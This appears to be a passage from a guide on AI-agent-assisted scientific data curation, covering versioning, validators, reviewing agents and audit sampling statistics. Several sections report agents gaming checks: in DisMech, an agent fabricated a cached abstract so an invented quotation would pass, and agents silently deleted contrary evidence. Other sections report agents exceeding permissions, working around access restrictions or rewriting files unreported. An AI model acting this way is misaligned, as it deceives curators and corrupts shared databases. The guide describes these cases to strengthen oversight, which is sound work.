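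The versions form a graph, with each arrow representing the script that turned one version into the next. Undoing a step moves a marker back to the earlier version and deletes nothing. If the curator then makes a different change, the graph branches, and both branches remain available. Anyone with the raw data can rebuild a version by running the scripts that lead to it.

Suppose a script in the fasting job drops all the genes marked "<0.001" between versions 3 and 4. The curator can compare the two versions, find the faulty filter in the script that produced version 4 and return to version 3. A closing message such as "I cleaned the p-value column" would not help the curator locate the error.

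### From 89 million GPS points to 2.6 million

In March 2026, Scrub Data's developers used it with Codex and GPT-5.4 to build a collection of animal tracks for testing programs that predict where an animal will go next.

| Stage | GPS points |
|---|---|
| Raw data from 234 studies | 89 million |
| About one point per animal per hour | 14 million |
| At most two years per animal and 15 animals per study | 5.9 million |
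| After the curators inspected each study | 2.6 million |

The agent first built an interactive map that drew each animal's track in its own colour, with a slider for moving through time. The curators saw from the map that some tags recorded a position every second and others much less often. They asked the agent to thin the data to one point per hour for each animal, and to propose a method before starting.

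The agent pointed out that "one point per hour" has two meanings. A clock-hour rule keeps one point from each hour of the day, so it could keep points at 09:59 and 10:00, a minute apart. A rolling-hour rule keeps a point only if at least 60 minutes have passed since the last one it kept. The agent recommended the rolling-hour rule.

The curator accepted the rolling hour but asked for 30 minutes of tolerance. Without it, a tag that records every 59 minutes would lose half its data. The script would keep the point at 09:00, reject the one at 09:59 for being a minute early, and keep the next at 10:58. The final script selects from the points recorded 30 to 90 minutes after the last one it kept, and keeps the point closest to 60 minutes. If there is no point in that window, it keeps the next later point and treats the interval as a gap in the track.

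The curators then went through the remaining animals study by study. Typing a request for each change was slow, so they had the agent add buttons, for example to remove an animal with a faulty track or to choose six of the remaining animals at random. Each button opened a box for the curator's name and a reason. The script behind the random choice lists the selected animals by name, so running it again gives the same six.

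The map also showed that animals from the same local population often moved through the same places at the same time. If the training data included one animal's movements in June and the test data included its neighbour's, a program could score well by copying the first animal's movements. The curators therefore used the same date to divide training data from test data for all animals in a local population.

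Two curators finished the work in three days. The result covers 807 animals of 110 species from 147 studies. The abstract puts the final size at 2.5 million points, but the rest of the text puts it at 2.6 million.

### What the record reveals and what it can miss

The saved thinning script drops every row of any file that has no column for the sensor type, a rule that the curator and the agent never settled. The curator told the agent to keep only GPS rows, since some files also contain positions from other kinds of sensor. The agent had asked what to do if a file has a sensor-type column, but not what to do if the column is missing. The script lists the emptied files in its saved summary, but the command that the agent ran printed only two identifiers and the total number of rows kept. A reader can find the rule only because the script is part of the record. *Scrub Data* does not report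 whether any of the 87 excluded studies lost their data this way.

The server checks that a script finishes and that its output files exist. It can't check whether the curator wanted to keep files that lack a sensor column, so a wrong filter stays in the dataset's history permanently and can be repeated exactly. The case study doesn't include an error rate for the finished tracks or a comparison with curators working without the system.

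The record may also start too late. Up to 19 of the 234 studies came from outside Movebank, the repository that supplied the rest, and the agent wrote a separate conversion script for each study in a different format. These conversions seem to have happened before the first recorded version. If so, a mistake in one of them would look like part of the raw data.

Scrub Data also cannot guarantee that an agent uses only the interface. The agent has instructions to submit scripts to the server, but it runs on the same computer as the data and could edit the files directly. The developers have not seen this happen. They recommend using the system only with securely backed-up data.

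### What the agent may change

An agent told "do not edit the raw files" can still edit them unless permissions set by the operating system or the database prevent it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around data access restrictions, with minimal real-world impact.

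**Sources should be read-only.** The curator can keep the original papers and downloads in a folder that the agent's account can read but not change, and give the agent a database login that allows only queries. During the chatbot review, a user interrupted an agent that was translating foreign-language records. By then the agent had rewritten the list of papers but had not yet reported its changes. The coordinator checked only new output files, so it did not check the altered list. Cruz and colleagues propose that agents put their notes in new files, and that software compare checksums of the originals. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it almost certainly changes if the file does.

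The agent should not be able to write to files that control the system either. In one of Wu's incidents, the assistant saved a note in `HEARTBEAT.md`, which it treated as scratch paper. Any text in this file made the assistant answer with a fixed code, which the messaging software removed before delivery, so the owner received no replies for 13 hours. Wu's system now blocks the model's file tools from writing to such files. A curation project should protect its validator and provenance record in the same way, because an agent could otherwise make a failing check pass by editing the check.

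**The agent should make its changes in a staging copy first.** This keeps mistakes out of the public database, as the test server did at the Gene Ontology workshop. A program can then compare the staging copy with the published version and list every row the agent added, changed or deleted. If the curator asked the agent to add two papers and the list has 150 added rows and 120 deleted ones, something has gone wrong, even if the agent's message mentions only the additions.

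**A person should approve the changes before publication.** PARIS is supposed to stop at three points for a researcher's decision, but only the agents' instructions enforce this. In the review of AI tools, the progress file recorded that the user had approved the outline, but the outline was still marked as awaiting approval and the run log contained no decision. In the chatbot review, the researcher told the coordinator to decide which borderline papers to include. The coordinator applied its own rule to 72 papers and departed from the screening agent's recommendation on 15 of them. It recorded its reasons, but PARIS treats such a decision the same as one made by a person.

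Cruz and colleagues propose that the software continue only when it finds an approval file written by a human. This works only if the agent has no permission to create or edit that file. The approval should also contain the checksum of the approved version, so that it doesn't carry over to later changes. A separate program, with the only login that can write to the public database, can then publish the data if its checksum matches the one in the approval. The curator still has to decide which of the changed records to read before approving them.

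## What automatic checks and reviewing agents catch

A curator who has to approve 1,000 changed records can run automatic tests on them first. Each test checks only one thing about a record, so a record can pass many tests and still be wrong.

### What each check establishes

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 annotations, each assigning a Gene Ontology term to a gene. In 50 of them, the agent invented the term's identifier. In another 80, the identifier is real but the term is wrong for the gene. The other 870 are correct. A program that looks up every identifier will find all 50 invented ones but none of the 80 wrong terms. Once the curator removes the 50, every identifier is valid, but 80 of the remaining 950 annotations (8.4%) are still wrong.

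Other checks can find some of the 80. The table follows this imaginary batch through them, with the cheapest first.

| Check | What a pass establishes | Wrong annotations found | Wrong annotations left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Each field holds the right kind of value | 0 | 130 |
| Identifier exists | The ontology contains the term | 50 | 80 |
| Label matches identifier | The agent gave the term its official name | 15 | 65 |
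| Logical consistency | The field allows the term, and the record contradicts nothing in the ontology | 5 | 60 |
| Quotation is present | The quoted words occur in the source | 10 | 50 |
| Source supports the claim | The paper reports what the annotation states | Depends on the reader | Depends on the reader |

Before the last check, 920 annotations remain and 5.4% of them are wrong. Ordinary software can do all the earlier checks and gives the same answer every time. The last check requires a person or model that understands the paper. The validator in Balhoff and Lapp's phenotype study checked only format, identifiers and labels.

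### Schemas and reasoners

Curators of biological databases already have software for deterministic checks. A LinkML schema lists the fields of a record and the values each may hold. It can also restrict a field to one branch of an ontology, so that a cell type's identifier fails validation in a symptom field, even if the identifier is real.

ROBOT is a command-line program that runs quality checks on ontology files and can start a reasoner, a program that derives the consequences of an ontology's statements. For example, the Gene Ontology restricts the term "lactation" to mammals. If an agent assigns it to a chicken gene, the reasoner combines the restriction with the statements that chickens are birds and that no bird is a mammal, and reports a contradiction. If that last statement is missing, the reasoner reports nothing. It also accepts "lactation" for any mouse gene, even one unrelated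 to milk.

A 2026 talk, *Challenges with deploying agentic AI for biomedical data integration and curation*, argues that agents should work inside tools that biologists have spent years building, such as ROBOT, LinkML and the Ontology Development Kit, a standard set-up for building and testing ontologies. Agents tend to make things up, but they can run these tools as they work and see the same error messages a person would.

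According to the same talk, programs can't check some of the most valuable curation work, such as reconciling conflicting evidence and reorganising ontologies, because it has no simple right answer. The talk proposes scoring this work with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good result, and describes current evaluation as mostly informal.

### How DisMech checks terms and quotations

DisMech, the Disorder Mechanisms Knowledge Base, is the most fully documented attempt to build a database with language model agents. It describes how more than 1,600 diseases develop, from a faulty gene or an exposure to the symptoms. Agents in Claude Code and Codex write most of the content. Each change is submitted as a pull request, a proposal that maintainers can inspect before adding it to the main copy.

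*Agentic Biomedical Curation*, a draft paper on the DisMech project, argues that people who try to read everything agents produce fall behind and approve records they have not verified. DisMech's curators instead put much of their effort into the schema and the validators. Three programs test each pull request, and none of them uses a language model.

The first automatic check compares the record with the LinkML schema. The second checks that each ontology identifier exists and is paired with its official label. A separate field holds a more specific display name, so an agent can keep a clinical detail without altering the official label.

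The third program checks quotations by searching for the quoted words in the text of each cited source, which DisMech stores in a local folder called a cache. LinkML's *Advanced Usage* shows a record about the protein MUC1 with the invented supporting text "MUC1 inhibits T cell activation". The program rejects the record because the cited paper does not contain that sentence.

Checking the references that agents supply can catch many errors. Mungall and Caufield (2026), in *DisMech*, put the error rate at about 15% for PubMed identifiers supplied by deep research agents. An audit in Google Research's *Science One Framework* looked up the references of several automated research systems in live databases and found that as many as 21% of the worst system's references did not exist. All the references from Google Research's own system existed, because it retrieves each reference instead of generating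 it from memory.

According to LinkML's *How It Works*, the program converts both texts to lower case and removes punctuation and bracketed notes before comparing them, although the draft describes the matching as strict, with no normalisation of the text. This prevents needless rejections, but it could also let errors through. A hyphen used as a minus sign is removed, so "a log2 fold change of 1.2" would match a paper that reports "-1.2", turning a fall in the fasting table into a rise. LinkML also accepts an ellipsis in place of omitted words, so "fasting did ... raise expression" could pass when the paper has "fasting did not raise expression".

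The check also needs the right text to search. In February 2026, Mungall and Caufield listed as a limitation that quotations came only from abstracts, whereas many of the facts a curator needs are in tables. DisMech gets around this for databases with a program that converts each entry into a text file containing a table, so an agent can quote a row as it would a sentence. The same method would also suit supplementary spreadsheets.

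The program cannot check a record that has no quotation. An internal DisMech review from July 2026 found that only 47.1% of the 17,912 causal links between steps in a disease had evidence of their own.

According to the same review, nobody has run a controlled experiment to test what each check contributes. The draft's statement that the schema check catches the most errors is based on the developers' experience. They plan to plant a single error in each of a set of valid records, then count how many each program, an AI reviewer and human experts find.

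### Genuine quotations that don't support the record

Suppose a row in the fasting table records that a gene's expression doubled in the liver after 24 hours. Its supporting quotation, "expression doubled after a 24-hour fast", is in the paper, but in a paragraph about muscle. The gene, the number and the quoted words are all real, so every deterministic check passes. A longer quotation that included the previous sentence or the section heading would make the mistake easier to spot.

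DisMech's developers have found several errors of this kind. Agents described a symptom as "frequent" and cited papers that linked it to the disease but didn't say how often it occurred. They also classified case reports on animals as evidence from human patients. The developers added rules against both errors to the schema and the contributor guide, but they still rely on an AI reviewer and people to catch such cases.

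An entire record can be about the wrong disease. When Mungall and Caufield worked on a very rare disorder caused by the gene LIPT2, a deep research agent returned a report on a different disease. According to DisMech's internal review, such mix-ups are dangerous because the paper, the quotation and the ontology term can all be valid even when the report behind them is about the wrong disease. Comparing the gene named in the source with the gene in the record would catch many of these cases.

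DisMech's *Disclaimer* says that its checks do not guarantee scientific correctness. It describes human review as an approval step for each pull request, in which reviewers do not work out every statement from scratch. Some scheduled changes can enter the database automatically once the required checks pass.

### Comparing the request with the executed query

When an agent calculates a record, there is no sentence to quote as support, but a reviewer can compare the query or script that produced the record with the request. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, propose that an agent first write an execution contract, a short structured list of the tables, filters, join keys, groupings and formulas it intends to use. A program can then test whether the query contains each listed item, whether the named columns exist and whether the final answer matches the query's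 result. RADAR, by contrast, mainly tests operations against the contents of the data.

The contract for one step of the fasting job might list the filter "tissue = liver". If the agent's script omits this filter, the result is still right for a paper that studied only liver. Checking the answer would not reveal the fault, and the same script would add muscle samples to the table as soon as a paper included them. Dutta and Moharir measure how often this happens with

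CAIT = correct answers with an invalid trace / all correct answers

where CAIT stands for "correct answer, invalid trace" and the trace is the recorded computation.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, wrote database queries to answer 100 questions from the BIRD Mini-Dev benchmark. A program compared each query with the benchmark's reference query and marked the attempt as failed if the query did not run or had a fault such as a missing filter or a wrong join.

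| What the model wrote | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace | Valid traces | Valid traces with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query only | 20 | 11 | 39 | 30 |
| Summary in words, then query | 22 | 13 | 43 | 34 |
| Contract, then query | 24 | 11 | 40 | 27 |

About half of the correct answers had an invalid trace. There were so few correct answers that the margins of error are wide (26% to 67% for the contract prompt), so we can't tell from this test which way of prompting is best. The program also rejected some queries that differed in wording from the reference but might have been equivalent, so the true share of invalid traces may be lower.

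The last column, derived from the published figures, shows that most of the traces that passed led to an answer that did not match the reference. Some of these answers may reflect another defensible reading of the question, but a valid trace was still weak evidence that the answer was right.

The model's description of its work did not reliably match the query either. When the model first summarised the steps in words, 83 queries ran, but the program rated only 67 answers as consistent with both the query and the summary. Google Research's audit found larger mismatches between description and code. Several systems produced descriptions of sophisticated methods, such as "hybrid neuro-symbolic solvers", when their code contained a simple fixed rule.

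A curator would not have a reference query to compare with. A program can still check whether the query matches the contract, but not whether the contract fits the request. If the agent misunderstood "fasted" and put the wrong group of mice in the contract, the query would still match it. The curator should read the contract, which is usually much shorter than the script, before the agent runs anything.

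### Agents that review other agents' work

A quotation validator does not check whether a paper supports a claim. A curator takes several minutes to read a paper and decide this, so developers have begun to give the job to agents too. Mazumdar and colleagues announced one such agent, Citation Checker, alongside Dataset Curator. Abdullahi describes Citation Checker's task as checking whether cited papers support the claims made about them.

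Turner (2026, *Agent Skill*) wrote a similar skill with the same name, which runs in Claude Code and Codex and checks manuscripts in three steps. The agent first matches the citations in the text with the reference list. It then looks up each reference in databases such as Crossref and PubMed. Finally, it tries to find the full text and reads the relevant passages to check whether the manuscript claims more than the evidence supports, gives different numbers, or relies on results from another species or population.

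In one of Turner's own drafts, the skill found that he had cited a 2009 article on combining teaching and research when he meant the same two authors' 2007 article on collaboration. Both articles exist, so a lookup alone would have missed the error. One draft is not enough to estimate how many errors the skill misses.

Reviewers also need access to the paper. When a paper is behind a paywall, *BibAgent* (2026) proposes that an agent collect what later papers wrote about it and decline to judge if those accounts are too few or conflict. This could expose a citation that is plainly off topic. It works poorly when a curator needs a number, because later papers seldom repeat the contents of a supplementary table. A misreading that many authors have copied would also look like support.

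The most extensive measurements come from economics. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested how well language models detect errors in papers that evaluate public policies. The first reasoning models found around 30% of the errors. About 18 months later, in February 2026, the best models found five in six. In July 2026, Codex 5.6 Sol reached a 99% detection rate on papers with a single error.

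That is a remarkable improvement, but recall falls when a paper contains several errors, and a large batch of records usually contains several. The models' confidence scores were also too unreliable to use for deciding which papers a person could skip. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured false alarms on an earlier model, so the 99% has no matching false-alarm rate, which matters because a model can raise its recall by flagging more.

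False alarms matter most when errors are rare. Suppose a reviewing agent examines the 920 annotations that remained after the deterministic checks. It flags 45 of the 50 wrong annotations and 87 (10%) of the 870 correct ones. The curator reads 132 annotations, about two thirds of which are correct. That is still much less reading than checking all 920, and only 5 of the 788 unflagged annotations are wrong. If the agent's recall were 60% instead of 90%, 20 errors would remain unflagged.

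Reviewing agents can do much worse than this example on real curation work. Agents in the DISCERN tests raised false alarms in most attempts on clean data, and the reviewing agent in PARIS missed all the conflicting totals. DisMech therefore treats its AI reviewer's findings as advice, while a failure in a required deterministic check blocks the change. Curators who disagree with the reviewer give their reasons in the pull request, and the developers use repeated disagreements to find rules that need clearer wording.

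### What makes a reviewer independent

A review is most useful when the reviewer makes different mistakes from the author. For example, if two reviewers each miss 10% of errors independently, only 1% of errors get past both. The second reviewer catches nothing new if they always miss the same errors.

**The reviewer should read the original source.** If it compared a record with a paraphrased abstract, like those in PARIS, it could find perfect agreement even if the paraphrase had left out the muscle samples. The same could happen if it compared the record with a cache that the author agent can edit.

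The reviewer should also start in a separate context, with only the record, the source and the rules. The context of the agent that wrote the record contains its earlier reasoning, including any wrong assumptions. If that agent decided early on that a paper's ratios were fed over fasted, the decision would still be in its context when it was asked to check its work in the same session. A reviewer starting in a new context has to find the direction of the ratios in the paper.

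**A reviewing agent should preferably use a different model.** *Deliberative Curation* proposes rules for knowledge bases that agents maintain together. It argues that the wisdom of crowds depends on people making independent errors, and that agents built on the same model break this assumption. It also argues that agents' tendency to agree with one another undermines group discussion. Reviewers should therefore record their verdicts before they see anyone else's.

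Running the same model again exposes only the errors that vary between runs, as in Romanov and colleagues' extraction tests. A different model can help catch errors that recur every time, but models from different companies learn from many of the same papers, so they could share an outdated account of a protein such as TCF25.

DisMech's setup in early 2026 was weak in this respect because, as Mungall and Caufield describe it, Claude improved incomplete entries in scheduled jobs and Claude Code reviewed the pull requests. The project plans an experiment to measure how much the findings of validators, AI reviewers and experts overlap. Until someone publishes such figures for curation, a curator shouldn't multiply two models' miss rates as if their errors were independent.

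### When the agent edits a record until it passes

An agent that receives an error message can correct the mistake or just change the output enough to pass the check. Suppose the curator of the batch of 1,000 annotations sends the 50 invented identifiers back to the agent instead of deleting them. The agent replaces each with a real identifier, but picks the wrong term in 20 cases. The validator now accepts all 1,000 annotations because their identifiers are valid, but 100 are wrong, including 20 that it had previously flagged.

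A more serious case occurred in DisMech, where an agent had to add a symptom to a disease record and supplied a plausible quotation. The validator rejected the quotation because its words were not in the cache. The agent had instructions to resolve the failure, so it created a cache file with an invented abstract that contained the quotation, and all three checks then passed.

The developers responded with a rule that only the download program may create cache files and a test for files with the wrong structure. A fake file with the right structure would still pass, because nothing compares the cached text with the original. DisMech's internal review found that the project's settings did not stop agents from writing to the cache, which an early draft had called "non-fabricatable". The developers now propose to block direct writes where the harness allows it, and to download cached papers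 again and compare the texts.

Agents can also satisfy a validator without changing the cache. An agent might shorten a quotation until it matches, move the claim to a vaguer term or delete the record that caused the error. DisMech's draft lists silently removing evidence against a claim among the failures its developers observed. Comparing the old and new versions reveals such a deletion, but a validator that checks only the new version can't detect it.

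Telling the agent to "correct the record from the source, or mark it unresolved" lets it stop without making a fix, whereas "fix the error" leaves only one acceptable outcome. In the SilentGuard experiments, wrong counts fell sharply once agents had both a warning and permission to decline. The harness can save every rejected version with its error message, so that a curator can see whether the agent went back to the paper or only changed the words that failed the check.

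## How curators should audit the output

Automatic checks and reviewing agents leave some errors behind, so a curator also has to compare part of the output with the original papers. Suppose the fasting job has produced 10,000 records from 50 papers, 200 from each. At three minutes per record, checking them all would take 500 hours. A smaller audit can still measure how good the table is and find its most common errors:

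1. Decide how many errors the database can tolerate.
2. Test the agent on papers whose correct records are known.
3. Read the scripts and the decision rules.
4. Check a random sample of records against the papers.
5. Extract facts from a sample of papers and look for them in the table.
6. Trace each error to its cause and correct every record it affected.
7. Repeat the audit after a change of model, skill or source database.

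### How many errors to tolerate

Curators should decide what error rate they will accept before they see the results, because 3% can look acceptable once the table is finished. In a table of 10,000 records, a 1% error rate means 100 wrong records. A laboratory that wants a list of genes to test further could probably accept that. According to Wood and colleagues, curated databases aim for almost no errors in facts from experiments, since other records build on those facts.

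Curators should set separate limits on wrong records and missing records. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared data extraction by people working unaided with extraction by a Claude model whose output a person then checked. The comparison used 9,341 data items from 63 studies in six ongoing systematic reviews, which collect all the research on a medical question. The judges did not know which method had produced which answer.

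The unaided reviewers got 11.0% of the items wrong, and the reviewers with AI got 9.0% wrong. Missed items were the most frequent error in both groups. About 99% of the values each group extracted were right, but the unaided reviewers found only 86.5% of the values they should have, and the reviewers with AI found 89.4%. A 1% limit on wrong records is therefore realistic for careful work, but neither group achieved enough recall to meet a 99% requirement.

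Audits should also account for the severity of errors. Gartlehner and colleagues found major errors in 2.7% of the unaided items and 2.5% of the AI-assisted ones. In the fasting table, a reversed direction of change is a major error, and a tissue term that is slightly too broad is a minor one. A curator might allow major errors in 1% of items and minor errors in 5%.

### A pilot on papers with known answers

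Before the agent processes all 50 papers, curators should run it on a few for which they have made a gold standard. Ten would be a reasonable start, with five for improving the skill and five held back for the final test. At least one paper should contain no suitable data, so that curators can see whether the agent produces rows anyway.

The people who make the gold standard should label the data before they see the agent's output. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 crowdworkers to assign themes to quotes from community conversations. Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. When workers did not see GPT-4's suggested labels, the majority agreed with 40% of them. When other workers saw the suggestions, agreement rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen displayed them.

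GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked unaided and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions, although its answers were the same in both comparisons. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster. The themes were open to interpretation and the workers were not experts, so the effect is probably smaller for a curator who copies a number from a table. Choosing between two similar ontology terms is closer to the workers' task.

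Some projects already use the safer order, in which people do the work before they see the model's output. In *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026), people extracted every comparison, GPT-4 checked their work, and a person settled each disagreement. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labels attributes of speakers in text, shows annotators the model's answer only after they have recorded their own.

Curators who work without seeing the agent's output also miss data. In *WhoSaidIt*, an expert re-examined texts on which the model and the annotators had disagreed. The annotators' original labels had a precision above 0.9 for eight of nine attributes, but their recall was often around 0.5. The agent's extra rows can therefore help to complete a gold standard, provided that curators finish their own extraction first and then add only what the paper supports.

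### Reading the scripts and the rules

One wrong line in a script can affect thousands of records, and reading a hundred lines often takes less time than checking a hundred records. A curator who doesn't program can ask a colleague to read the script, or ask the agent to explain each filter, join and conversion next to the line that performs it. The explanation should appear beside the code because an agent's description does not always match the code it ran.

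The curator can also test the script on a small file, writing five or six rows by hand and working out the correct result for each. One row might give the ratio of fed to fasted expression as 0.5. The script should then return a log2(fasted/fed) of 1, because expression doubled during the fast. Other rows could contain "<0.001", a blank, a missing-value code and a sample number that starts with zero.

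The curator also needs a list of the decisions that the skill did not settle. For example, the agent may have had to decide whether to keep both fasts from a paper that reports 12 and 24 hours, or whether to copy the nominal or adjusted p-values from a supplement that gives both. The agent can record these decisions as they come up, and the curator can approve or change them before the agent applies them to the other papers.

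### Checking a random sample of records

Next, the curator should compare a sample of records with their sources. The curator should draw the sample with a random number generator rather than let the agent choose it, and should save the generator's seed so that others can reproduce the sample.

Suppose the curator checks 300 records and finds no errors. If a share p of the table is wrong, the probability of drawing 300 correct records is about (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is 0.00994, so the curator can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the records are wrong. A table of 10,000 records could therefore still contain about 100 wrong ones. If a sample of n records contains no errors, the 95% upper bound on the share of wrong records is roughly 3/n.

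If six of the 300 are wrong, the estimated error rate is 2%, or 200 records in the whole table. The 95% interval runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%, or 70 to 430 records. The table fails a 1% limit because the curator can't show that it meets the limit, although the true rate could still be slightly below 1%.

A rule that demands zero errors is strict, because a table with an error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of producing a sample of 300 with no errors. A larger sample leaves room for some errors. For example, two errors in 630 records also give an upper bound of about 1%. The curator should fix the sample size in advance, because someone who keeps adding records until the result looks good will pass too many bad tables.

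### Errors that come in clusters

A random sample from the whole table gives these bounds even if the errors are concentrated in a few papers. But 300 random records will come from nearly all 50 papers, and the curator may prefer to open only ten papers and check 30 records in each. Suppose all 200 wrong records come from paper 12, where the agent reversed the direction of every change. If the ten papers are chosen at random, there is an 80% chance that paper 12 is not among them, and the curator will then find no errors.

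The design effect measures how much information such clustering costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of records checked per paper, and ρ is the intra-paper correlation. ρ is 0 if errors do not cluster by paper, and 1 if each paper's records are either all right or all wrong. With 30 records per paper and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 9.7. The 300 records then carry about as much information as 31 independent ones, so finding no errors gives an upper bound on the error rate of about 10% instead of 1%.

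Clustering also matters when a curator uses the audit to predict the agent's error rate on new papers. With six records from each of the 50 papers and a within-paper correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5, so the 300 records are equivalent to 120 independent ones. If none is wrong, the upper bound on the error rate for similar papers is 2.5%. If six are wrong, the interval around the 2% estimate widens to roughly 0.3–6.4%.

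The 0.3 is only an example, and a curator can estimate ρ from the pilot. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) estimated a design effect of 1.25 from earlier annotations of company reports while planning an experiment. Errors can also cluster by script. If one script converted the units for 20 papers, its mistakes affect all 20, so the sample should include output from every script.

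### Sampling difficult fields more heavily

Error rates differ between kinds of data. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study in health economics, found that 8.9% of the extracted patient characteristics were incorrect, compared with 25.4% of the costs. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on orthopaedic papers. At least one of the models was right for more than 90% of the fields on study design, injuries and outcomes, but only about 84% of those on participants and surgical details. The models often assigned a technique to the wrong operation, such as the first operation instead of a later revision.

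It therefore makes sense to check more records from the difficult groups, as long as the curator corrects for this in the estimate. Suppose 9,000 records come from text and tables and 1,000 from figures. The curator checks 150 of each and finds one error in the first group and 15 in the second. The raw rate is 16/300, or 5.3%, but figures make up half of the sample and only a tenth of the table. The estimate for the whole table is

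0.9 × (1/150) + 0.1 × (15/150) = 0.016

or 1.6%. About 100 of the estimated 160 wrong records come from figures, so the curator could bring the table close to the 1% limit by checking only those 1,000 records again.

### Looking for what is missing

Checking a sample of the agent's records measures precision but not recall, even though omissions are often the more common fault. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping*, OpenAI's o3-mini made 164 errors, of which 83 were omissions and 14 were invented data. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) found high precision and poor recall in every model it tested on medical trials. Prompts written for the specific task raised recall by up to 15%.

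To measure recall, the curator has to start from the papers. A second person who has not seen the table reads a random sample of papers and extracts every fact within the skill's scope. If 170 of 200 extracted facts are in the table, the estimated recall is 85%, with an interval of roughly 79–90% assuming the facts are independent. Facts from the same paper tend to be missing together, so the true interval is wider.

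If 98% of the table's 10,000 records are correct, 9,800 are right and 200 are wrong. At 85% recall, a complete table would have about 11,500 correct records (9,800/0.85), so about 1,700 are missing, more than eight times the number that are wrong.

The person who extracts the facts should include those in figures and supplements, since the agent may have skipped them. Before counting a fact as missing, someone should search the table for it under other gene names. Curators can also use the 30 missing facts to work out why the agent missed them. If 18 of them come from second sheets of spreadsheets, the script probably opened only the first sheet.

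This test covers only the papers that the agent used. To find papers that it wrongly rejected, the curator can read a random sample of the rejects. Suppose the agent rejected 2,000 papers, and three out of 100 sampled rejects contain suitable data. That suggests 60 missed papers, more than the 50 in the table, though the interval is wide (about 12 to 170). Papers that the search never returned need another test, such as comparing the search results with a list of relevant papers from a published review.

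### What reviewers overlook

All these calculations assume that whoever checks a record notices when it is wrong. But people tend to rely too much on automatic suggestions, which is called automation bias. In its summary of earlier research, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the software did not flag it.

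Beck and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to checking extracted data. They showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a value for a given year and type of emission, and asked them whether the value was correct. The screen attributed the values to an AI, but the researchers had written them and based the errors on the kinds of mistake that language models made in an earlier study.

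| Error in the suggested value | Participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| Typing error, such as two swapped digits | 82% |
| Right number from the wrong cell | About 77% |
| Number that breaks the rules for what to extract | 31% |

Every screen showed the rules. One required emissions for the whole company, so a figure for part of the company was wrong even if it appeared in the table. The equivalent error in the fasting job is a nominal p-value in a column for adjusted p-values.

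Half the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected one. They missed more errors than the other half but also rejected fewer correct values, so their accuracy was about the same. A bonus for the most accurate 10% had no clear effect. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, but they also changed more correct values.

The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't separate the effect of automation bias from that of the task's difficulty. The participants were crowdworkers, and a trained curator would know the rules better. But four of the seven scored values were wrong, and a curator who meets one error in 50 records may well be less alert.

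Gartlehner and colleagues found that reviewers who checked AI extractions in real projects made no more errors than people who worked without AI. The reviewers also saved a median of 41 minutes per study, although time was difficult to track. Checks by trained people can evidently work, but these left about one item in ten wrong or missing.

People also skip some of the checking in everyday use. Clinicians surveyed for *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* reported verifying 70% of AI-drafted text on average. Those who trusted the tools more checked less, and those who had encountered errors before checked more. The survey couldn't determine whether some skipped only the passages they considered safe.

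The best-supported remedy for over-reliance is to have people decide before they see the AI's suggestion. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. Explanations from the AI can increase it, unless they make checking the answer much easier than doing the task alone. In an audit, the reviewer can receive the paper, the gene and the field definition, write down the value and only then see the agent's answer. This takes too long for 10,000 records but is practical for 300.

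### Measuring how many errors reviewers miss

Curators can estimate what share of errors a reviewer catches by planting known errors in the sample. Suppose someone alters 20 extra records in a copy of the table and mixes them in with the 300 sampled records. The reviewer finds six real errors and 16 of the 20 planted ones, a detection rate of 80%. The corrected number of real errors is 6/0.8 = 7.5, which raises the estimated error rate from 2% to 2.5%. If the reviewer had found no real errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be 3/(300 × 0.8), or 1.25%, instead of 1%. Twenty planted errors give only a rough detection rate, with an interval from about 56% to 94%.

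The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. If the planted errors are all typing errors, a reviewer might find 82% of them, as in Beck and colleagues' experiment, and the curator would estimate from six detected real errors that there are about seven in total. If the real errors break extraction rules and the reviewer detects only 31% of them, the total is about 19. A curator can take realistic examples from the pilot. Afterwards, a program should confirm that none of the altered records has entered the database.

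Curators can use the same test on a reviewing agent. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025) planted errors in a table that people had extracted for a literature review and asked a language model to check it. The model caught one of ten wrong publication dates. It missed all 40 cells with values that the researchers had moved to the wrong column or row, and cited page numbers to support them. It also accepted three of four random pieces of text. Newer models may do better, and a curator can test one in an afternoon.

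Two reviewers can also measure each other's misses if they check the same records independently. Suppose the first finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and eight errors are on both lists. The first reviewer found eight of the second's ten, which suggests a detection rate of 80%. The 12 errors on the first list would then be 80% of the total, so the total is 12/0.8 = 15. In general,

estimated total = (first reviewer's errors × second reviewer's errors) / shared errors

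Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different errors, so about one remains.

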